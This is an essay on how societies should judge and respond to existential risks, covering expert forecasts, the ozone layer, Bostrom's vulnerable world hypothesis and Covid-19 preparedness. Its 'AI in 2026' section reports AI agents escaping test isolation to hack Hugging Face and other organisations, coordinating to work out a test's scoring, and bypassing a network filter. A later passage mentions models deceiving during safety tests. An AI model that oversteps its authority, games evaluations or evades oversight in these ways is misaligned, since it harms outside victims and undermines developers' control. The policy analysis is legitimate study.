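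Beard and colleagues recommend using structured methods more often to collect expert opinion, especially on AI. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts give their estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Careful questioning can also help when experts refuse to give an estimate. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still thought it was impossible, and that expert cited confidence in public health services.

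The 2022 tournament was a structured exercise similar to those the review had called for, and its participants' estimates remained far apart. The exercise was still useful, because such methods can measure disagreement among informed people even when they cannot reduce it. A government that knows the estimates range from almost zero to 12% is better informed than one that has heard only the median. The review also praises the United Nations' climate panel for stating separately how likely an outcome is and how confident the panel is in that judgement. With both pieces of information, an official could distinguish a 3% estimate based on thousands of observations of an asteroid from a 3% estimate based on a survey.

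### Ignorance is no reason to expect safety

Some people go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and take the lack of good estimates as a reason to keep developing AI. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the results of a change as radical as AI. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many, and thought society should go ahead, partly because China would do so anyway.

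The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but people would be right to worry. Alexander also showed that the choice of reference class can easily decide the answer. Humans have made many major inventions and none has wiped them out, which suggests a risk near zero, but earlier human species died out when more intelligent ones appeared, which suggests a risk near 100%.

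Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't support a low estimate, though it doesn't support a high one either. Cowen can reply that his case never depended on ignorance alone, because he also expected AI to bring large benefits and thought it unrealistic for one country to stop. Those claims about the effects of restriction need their own evidence. So does Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement of probability about an unprecedented situation. They have no better reference class for it than their opponents have for extinction.

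### Which decisions need a number

Even if every policy implies some judgement about likelihood, how precise that judgement must be depends on what the policy costs. As with the invented table, a rough estimate is enough unless the credible figures fall on both sides of the probability at which the policy's expected benefit equals its cost. Posner's backward calculation, adjusted for measures that remove only part of a danger, puts this threshold at *C*/(*f* × *L*), where *C* is the cost of the measure, *f* is the fraction of the danger it removes, and *L* is the loss the danger would cause.

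The tournament's figures can serve as an example. If the risk is the same in every decade from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, the experts' median of 3% to about 0.4%, and the experts' upper quartile of 12% to about 1.5%. Now compare two invented measures, leaving aside discounting and using the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for the deaths of all Americans:

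- A safety programme costs $100 billion over a decade and removes a tenth of the risk. Its threshold is about 0.03%, so it passes at either median.
- A restriction on AI costs 5% of American national income for a decade, or about $15.5 trillion, and removes half of the risk. Its threshold is about 0.9%, so it fails at both medians but passes at the experts' upper quartile.

The first decision doesn't require settling the dispute between the two groups, though it does require some confidence that the programme works. A superforecaster in the lowest quartile would still reject the programme. The second decision requires a probability accurate to within a factor of two or three near the threshold, and no existing method can supply one for AI. Anyone who wants to impose or reject such a costly measure also has to rely on something else, such as a rule for choosing under deep uncertainty or a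 moral view about who must justify the risk.

A government dividing a fixed budget among several dangers often needs only to rank them by how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk. This ranking may differ from a ranking by probability. Both groups in the tournament thought AI more likely to cause extinction by 2100 than nuclear war or engineered pathogens, although they disagreed about how likely it was, but the most likely danger may not be the best one to spend on first. Asteroids are among the least likely causes of extinction in the next century, yet searching for them was worthwhile because astronomers knew what to look for and could tell what share they had found.

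Some measures can be justified without estimating the probability of a risk or ranking it against others. Astronomers had good reason to keep observing the asteroid 2024 YR4 whether its chance of impact was 1% or 3%, because a few nights of telescope time cost little and could show whether it would hit Earth. Requiring AI developers to report serious incidents is also justified if the reports take little effort to prepare and help in dealing with ordinary accidents. A government doesn't need a forecast of extinction to build the pandemic defences that Shulman and Thornley justified by the cost of Covid-19.

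## Would there be warning and a second chance?

A society that cannot estimate a danger may still handle it safely if its mistakes show up early and it can correct them. Thalidomide, a sedative introduced in the late 1950s, caused severe deformities in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Few people had foreseen the harm, and it led Britain to tighten its regulation of medicines in the 1960s. Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf cites the case in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) as an example of a survivable disaster that forces a government to act. People who disagree about precaution often disagree about whether an existential risk would give such a warning.

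### What learning from error requires

A society can learn from its errors only if the danger first does visible harm that falls short of ruin, and if people can then act before the catastrophe. Acting takes longer than it seems, because somebody has to notice the harm, others have to agree on its cause, governments or firms have to settle on a remedy, and the remedy has to take effect.

Suppose that each year a technology has a 1% chance of causing an accident that alarms everyone, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The accident is ten times as likely, so the chance that it comes first is ten in eleven, or about 91%. If society then needs 20 years to make the technology safe, and the annual risk of catastrophe stays the same, it has a 98% chance of surviving those years. The overall chance that society gets a warning and makes the technology safe in time is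 therefore about 89%.

Now suppose that the technology becomes more powerful in the meantime, so that after the accident the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. The chance of surviving 20 such years is 36%, and the overall chance of a successful correction falls to 33%. If society could respond in two years instead of 20, the overall chance would rise to 82%. People who rely on correction are therefore assuming that the danger causes warnings much more often than catastrophes, and that society can respond faster than the danger grows.

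### The ozone layer as a test

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

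The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone from them, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. This precaution was fairly cheap because manufacturers had other propellants. Concern then faded. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the eventual loss of ozone would be more than 15%, but in 1984 it lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

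In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as probable errors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Measurements from aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine was causing the hole, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs.

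The spray-can bans were a precaution, while the complete phase-out was a correction. The 1987 treaty falls in between, because governments signed it after the hole had frightened people but while its cause was still in dispute. The correction also relied on earlier research. If Molina and Rowland had not worked out the chemistry in 1974, scientists who saw the hole in 1985 would have had to start by working out what could destroy ozone. The case therefore supports early research and cheap early measures more than it supports waiting until harm appears.

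The remedy was slow even after governments had agreed on it, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, from the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world but only by about 2066 over Antarctica, nearly 80 years after the treaty. Humanity could withstand the delay because the worst damage was seasonal and far from most people. It also helped that few companies made CFCs and that they could develop substitutes.

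Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought luck had played a large part. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. In his Nobel lecture, he said that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, they would probably have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

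### Inventions that devastate by default

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) raises a more general worry similar to Crutzen's bromine example. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If it ever does, it will be unable to un-invent the technology.

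Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the present state of the world. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade, so it includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

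He describes four kinds of black ball, which would give very different amounts of warning:

- A technology could allow individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a history in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The loss of the first city would be an unmistakable warning, but governments could not get rid of all the glass or make everyone forget the method.
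- A technology could give powerful states a strong incentive to use destructive weapons. Nuclear war would have been much more likely, for example, if whichever side struck first could have expected to escape retaliation. A near miss might make both sides more careful, or more eager to strike first next time.
- A technology could tempt a great many people to do slight harm that adds up to devastation. In Bostrom's example, greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures shoot up.
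- A technology could carry a hidden danger that destroys civilisation by accident when people first use it. The strangelet accident that Posner considered would be a disaster of this kind, and nobody would get a warning from an earlier failure.

Bostrom considers several remedies and finds most of them too weak to work in general. Ending all technological development would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help only a little. Suppose the number of such people needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon could lie anywhere within a range of four powers of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would change the outcome across only 0.3 powers of ten in that range, so it would remove about 7.5% of the risk. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% to 10%.

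Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need much stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. He thinks more than one person in a million could plausibly be both willing to use such a weapon and impossible to deter. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

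He argues that for some inventions such a system would have to be running before anyone made the discovery, because a society that waited for a disaster to show that it needed surveillance would be too late. He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers instead of selling the machines. These would protect against fewer dangers but be much easier to reverse.

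Bostrom says very little in the paper about the drawbacks of surveillance, but he warns readers not to conclude that they are minor. Police who could intercept every would-be mass murderer could also intercept every opponent of the government, and citizens might then be unable to abolish the system by voting or protesting. If this led to permanent tyranny, it could itself be an existential catastrophe under his earlier definition. The hypothesis would have to be quite likely to justify this risk, and Bostrom does not claim that it is.

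### Vulnerable or friendly?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen had assumed something like this for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still do, without ever having argued for it.

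To show how a civilisation might be vulnerable without knowing it, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be practically unknown there. But once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sands alight. Burning magnesium takes oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire could keep burning and spread. Nothing in the inhabitants' experience would have warned them, and they had been safe only because they didn't know how to start such a fire. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but his argument doesn't depend on the details.

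Nielsen argues that an easy way to destroy the world could exist even if nature has never stumbled on it, because natural processes combine matter at random and, even over billions of years, produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. People who understand a danger can search for it directly.

Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. An inventor could refute the friendly view by finding a cheap method of killing everybody, but even that would not show that the discovery had been inevitable. A technology's danger also depends on what else a society has when it arrives. Fire threatens a city much less if the city has fire engines and building codes. He suspects that people therefore fall back on intuitions from their own training, so that a physicist who has studied chain reactions expects more nasty surprises from nature than an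 economist does.

In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thought that people would probably discover a simple and cheap "recipe for ruin" one day if present institutions continued. He also explained why it is hard to give a convincing warning about superintelligent AI. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not require superhuman intelligence. A strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster it predicted. Anyone who knew of a workable route would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. These points explain why there might be little public evidence of a real danger, but there would be just as little if the danger did not exist.

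Nielsen calls Bostrom's surveillance an extreme solution and suspects that others exist. He explores "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would detect preparations for mass destruction while giving strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. Most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and rarely divides the work among bodies with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried to do better. He has not produced a design, and a society would also have to make sure that the guarantees survived a change of government.

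Others expect dangers to build up gradually and visibly. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote in 1955 that technology would always be dangerous and that the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He was somewhat reassured that humanity had come through earlier tests. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect AI to spread over decades. Even Bostrom accepts that a black-ball technology might at first need rare skills and equipment, which could give society several years to prepare before ordinary people could use it.

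The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for this view. According to Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, fallout from the unexpectedly powerful Castle Bravo test of 1954 seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. The accident served as a warning, and the public outcry contributed to a treaty nine years later, in 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. But as Bostrom points out, there would have been no second chance if scientists had been wrong in 1945 about whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere.

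The ozone hole also shows that a cause can build up gradually while its effect appears abruptly. Manufacturers released CFCs for decades in amounts that could have been totalled, yet the hole surprised ozone researchers. A technology's slow spread is therefore only weak evidence that its worst effects will appear slowly.

### AI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the outside world, but between 11 and 13 July many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

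METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to work out how the test's scoring system worked.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed other incidents, in which its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic then halted external tests of its models' hacking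 abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

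On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two main reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster than before because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, and the agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of ability, if developers used them for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

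1. Outside evaluators with permanent access inside AI companies would check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, supported the essay. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Shapira (2026) cites in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

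President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026), he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and thought people were stoking fears of things that would not happen. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry described the American calls as fearmongering. But on 25 September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

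### Did the warning work?

These events can look like successful correction. The agents caused real but limited damage, and the victim disclosed the break-in within days. The developer traced it to its own agents a week after it ended, and outside investigators published an account the following month. Companies under intense competitive pressure then stopped some of their most valuable work and shelved a major release, although no law required them to. By comparison, the ozone treaty came 13 years after the warning of 1974. A supporter of correction can also argue that the agents got loose during tests, which are meant to reveal bad behaviour before a product's release.

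A less reassuring reading is that the warnings came late and the response depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The public learned of Anthropic's incidents more than three months after the earliest test. OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another escape in September, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, barely a week after METR's findings appeared. The most important government involved had refused to require a slowdown.

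The incidents show that some failures of AI agents are visible before they cause irreparable harm. They are weaker evidence about failures that an AI might conceal, because deception during a safety test leaves no outside victim with a reason to investigate, as a company has after a break-in. The time available to respond is also uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that a November 2026 METR report on how quickly AI research was accelerating led many people to shorten their forecasts, though he thought some had shortened them too much. If the shorter forecasts are right, a response that took months in 2026 may be too slow a year later.

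Society's ability to act looks weakest. John Strand, who runs a computer security company, told TechRadar that restrictions by one company or country would be hard to maintain until the United States, China and the main developers negotiated together. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough that rivals discussed limits. That comparison gives some hope, but the nuclear powers had years to reach that point.

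Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, describes a common hope that the first disasters will be large enough to convince everybody and small enough to survive (quoted by Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). The range between those two sizes may be narrow. The Hugging Face intrusion persuaded Amodei but evidently not Trump, and a disaster large enough to persuade everyone might be very hard to control.

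### Whether to slow down

Wolf thinks slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. The last condition matters most, since people can learn by trial and error from large, unfamiliar risks as long as they can contain each failure. He grants that the companies may want limits for selfish reasons, such as forming a cartel or heading off outside regulation. But he answers that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants, which can also do enormous damage. He expected competition between companies and countries to prevent much action. He wrote in The Irish Times that if a catastrophe followed, it would be too late to say "I told you so".

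In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), Katja Grace argued that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure that nobody stops it too much, because the stakes of over-regulation are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She also thought that a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compared someone who refuses to stop for fear of such a long halt to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

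Her comparison is convincing if the danger is likely and a stop is easy to reverse, but less so if the danger is very improbable. At the superforecasters' median estimate, the costly restriction in the previous section's example would lose more than it could be expected to save, even though extinction is much worse than a decade of slower growth. Someone who also counts the lives of future generations would accept such a restriction at a far lower risk. Grace's claim that a stop would not last is also a forecast about politics, and a temporary agency might protect its jobs and powers by staying in place after the reasons for creating it are gone.

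Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, says in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the opposite mistake is more likely, because societies tend to regulate technologies too heavily and he sees no strong reason for AI to be different. Campaigning for more regulation would then probably push society further past the best level. Barnett and Grace could both be right, since he is talking about which mistake is more likely and she is talking about which is worse. To decide between them, a government would need to know how much more likely one mistake is and how much worse the other is.

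Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is a harder critic to dismiss because he takes the dangers seriously. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. But he is sceptical of regulation and says democratic government is "meant to be reactive", with the government responding to the people's impulses. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, accepts that AI needs some regulation, but told Schlott in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that he was terrified of what democracies do when fear leads them to regulate something they do not understand.

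Ball's principle describes how Britain dealt with thalidomide and much of how the world dealt with the ozone hole. It is sound when the public can see the harm and survive it, but it offers no protection against a catastrophe that comes without a smaller one first. People who have just been frightened are also likely to write the hasty laws Etzioni fears. Governments can reduce both problems by preparing inspection powers and draft rules before an emergency. Preparing a rule does not oblige anyone to adopt it, so even people who oppose slowing down could accept this.

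### Observations that would favour each side

The case for relying on correction would be stronger if developers detected new kinds of failure sooner than they did in 2026, while the harm was still small. It would also be stronger if a company kept a pause in force until investigators had explained the failure, even though a competitor was pressing ahead, or if Congress turned the voluntary accord into law after the next incident. Finally, it would help if dangerous uses of AI remained difficult and expensive for years after experts first demonstrated them, because Bostrom's scenario of easy mass destruction requires that they quickly become cheap.

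The case for precaution would be stronger if a serious failure occurred without a smaller one first, or if models that had behaved well in every test behaved differently once in use. It would also be stronger if developers kept resuming work without knowing what had gone wrong, or if each new generation of models arrived before outsiders had finished studying the previous one. That problem had already affected Anthropic's laboratory trial, described earlier.

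Evidence that warnings arrive in time can accumulate for years without showing that the next danger will also come with one. The most decisive evidence against relying on a chance to correct mistakes would be a catastrophe that came without warning, and a society that waited for that evidence would get it too late to use it.

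## Does general capacity protect against particular catastrophes?

A society that gets no warning must rely on the defences it already has. In the invented table, general capacity scored 30 points when the danger was real. Whether that score should have been 0 depends on how a disaster would have to unfold to kill everyone. The Covid-19 pandemic also offers some evidence because researchers could compare how countries with different capacities fared against the same virus.

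### Three layers of defence

A disaster has to get past three defences before it causes extinction, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention stops the catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, in their narrower sense of the word, stops a global catastrophe from killing the last survivors or leaving them unable to recover. Write *c* for the probability that prevention fails, *g* for the probability that response fails once prevention has failed, and *e* for the probability that resilience fails once the other two have. The probability of extinction is then

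*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If these probabilities are, for example, 10%, 20% and 5%, *p* is 0.1%. Halving any of them halves *p*. But subtracting five percentage points halves *p* if applied to the first probability, cuts it by a quarter if applied to the second, and reduces it to zero if applied to the third. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask which probability they can halve the most times with the money they have. A large asteroid does global damage almost at once, so response can achieve little. The money should go to finding and diverting asteroids or to securing food supplies.

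A large budget should usually cover all three layers, because each layer gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. Suppose halving the chance that a layer fails costs $1 billion, and each further halving for the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A government with $3 billion can halve one layer's chance of failure twice, which cuts the overall risk to a quarter, or halve every layer's chance of failure once, which cuts it to an eighth.

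The formula suggests that general capacity can reduce the risk substantially. A measure that lowers each of the three probabilities by only a fifth nearly halves the risk, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. General weaknesses compound in the same way. A regional war that posed no extinction risk itself might still damage the international cooperation that several defences depend on. If it doubled all three probabilities, the risk would rise eightfold, to 0.8%.

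But few general measures strengthen every layer against every threat. An AI or a group trying to kill everyone could anticipate survival plans, so shelters and food stores might hardly lower *e*. The layers also affect one another. For example, travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

The formula counts only extinction. A government that also wants to avoid lesser disasters has a reason to spend more on prevention than the formula suggests, because halving *c* also prevents half of the smaller catastrophes, while halving *e* helps only after a global catastrophe has struck.

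### Spending on everything or on one thing

Suppose ten threats together carry a 1% risk of extinction. For the same price, a government can buy a general measure that cuts every risk by 5% or a targeted one that halves a single risk. The table gives the reduction in total risk, in percentage points.

| Invented case | General measure | Halving the largest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten threats of 0.1 each | 0.05 | 0.05 |
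| One threat of 0.91, nine of 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.455 |
| The same, but the general measure fails against the largest | 0.0045 | 0.455 |

The general and targeted measures reduce risk equally when it is spread evenly across threats. When one threat dominates, the targeted measure reduces risk about nine times as much, or about a hundred times as much if general capacity is useless against that threat.

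Suppose one threat dominates but the government cannot tell which. If it targets a threat at random, it reduces the risk by 0.05 points on average, the same as the general measure. But if experts raise its chance of picking the right threat from 10% to 20%, the average reduction rises to about 0.095 points. In this example, even a poor ability to identify the main threat makes targeting clearly better than the general measure. Targeted measures do nothing against threats missing from the list, though general capacity helps with those only if they do harm in familiar ways. The result also depends on the assumed 5%, which nobody has measured.

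General measures lower some risks more than others. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which parts of the world could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and other global catastrophes, and finds no place that is resilient to all of them. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems help against several threats, but many of these advantages conflict with one another. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need trade and international cooperation.

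*Extinction of the human species* defends general capacity more indirectly. It is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could kill everyone, but a civilisation that handled them well would have more resources and better institutions for facing a threat that could. This is plausible, though it supports working on particular catastrophes as much as building general capacity.

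### What Covid-19 tested

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, among other things. The United States came first with 83.5, and New Zealand came 35th with 54. By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from Covid-19, and New Zealand about 50.

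New Zealand achieved this without a good plan. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, write that its preparations focused narrowly on influenza, although experts had warned about coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak. Its decision-makers had not even considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, the measures that proved most effective. The country was able to improvise them, though being a remote island state made closing the border much easier.

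Comparisons of many countries are more informative than one such contrast. In a 2022 *Lancet* paper, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated total infections instead of relying on reported cases, and adjusted for factors such as age and season. They found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. The age of the population alone accounted for nearly half of the variation in that share.

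Defenders of the index suspect that reported deaths obscure the benefits of preparedness. A well-prepared country tests more people and registers more of its deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses most of them. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal times, while governments had reported only 5.4 million deaths from Covid-19.

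In a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues compared these excess deaths across 183 countries after adjusting for age. Countries with higher scores now tended to have lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than its score would predict.

This dispute is hard to settle. One of Ledesma's co-authors, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead the development of the index. More seriously, many poor countries have no complete record of deaths, so researchers must estimate excess deaths with models. If those models use a country's wealth or the quality of its health system as inputs, they may partly create the link with preparedness that researchers then find. The *Lancet* study also relied on modelled infections. Formal preparedness may well have saved lives, but the evidence doesn't show that a high score reliably protected a country.

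Trust was more clearly associated with success. In the *Lancet* study, countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, and among richer countries they also vaccinated more people. If the association were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 13% of infections, and raising trust between people to at least that level would have prevented about 40%. But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and governments cannot simply buy trust.

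Some evidence suggests that competent government also helps. Li-Lin Liang and colleagues found in 2020 that, among 169 countries, those with more effective governments had fewer deaths per recorded case, even after allowing for the number of tests. The result is less certain because they used official figures from early in the pandemic. Still, trust and competent administration are general capacities, useful in almost any emergency, and they seem to have mattered at least as much as plans written for epidemics.

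### Where the vaccines came from

General science and targeted research both contributed to the Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year.

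That vaccine and Moderna's both use messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a viral protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who were not working on coronaviruses, showed that changing one of RNA's building blocks stops it from causing a harmful inflammatory reaction. Other researchers had developed the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, partly to deliver drugs for unrelated diseases.

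The protein itself came from targeted work. The spike on a coronavirus changes shape when it enters a cell, and the immune system needs to recognise the earlier shape. Researchers studying MERS, a coronavirus disease identified in 2012, found that two small changes hold the spike in that shape. They published the method in 2017, having learned from similar work on a respiratory virus from another family. Both RNA vaccines used the two changes. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine did not use them, but its designers had already used the same technique in an experimental MERS vaccine.

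Governments also spent billions of dollars on vaccines before trials had shown them to work. They could afford this because they were rich, but they spent the money only after they had identified the threat.

General capacity and targeted research both contributed to the Covid-19 vaccines. Messenger RNA technology made it possible to develop a vaccine for a new virus within a year, and earlier work on related viruses showed what to put in it. The most useful preparation was for a family of threats, which is broader than preparing for a single threat but narrower than building general capacity. Both approaches have limits, as decades of general progress and well-funded targeted research have not produced an effective HIV vaccine.

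Covid-19 was also mild compared with a catastrophe that could cause extinction. It killed a small fraction of those it infected, and most people who grew food, ran power stations and made medicines could keep working. The pandemic therefore provides evidence about how societies respond to a catastrophe, but hardly any about whether survivors could recover from a global collapse.

### Weaknesses that many threats could exploit

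*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) argues that researchers pay too much attention to events that might kill everyone and too little to the weaknesses that would make those events deadly. It treats risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. Reducing any of these reduces the risk, as with the three layers of defence.

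They worry about slow "boring apocalypses", in which several weaknesses combine until a fairly small shock brings down a society. They sort the weaknesses partly by how people bring them about:

- **Omission:** nobody has arranged alternative food sources for the long winter that a huge volcanic eruption could cause.
- **Negligence:** the world relies on a few uniform staple crops, which a single disease might destroy.
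- **Intention:** nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false, because they think readiness deters attack.

The distinction matters because each kind needs a different remedy. More money might fix an omission, but an intentional weakness persists because somebody benefits from it. Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical fix for one hazard may give politicians an excuse to ignore harder problems. Such a fix could also make another hazard worse. AI surveillance, for example, might help catch terrorists preparing a pandemic, but it could also reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons and make nuclear war more likely.

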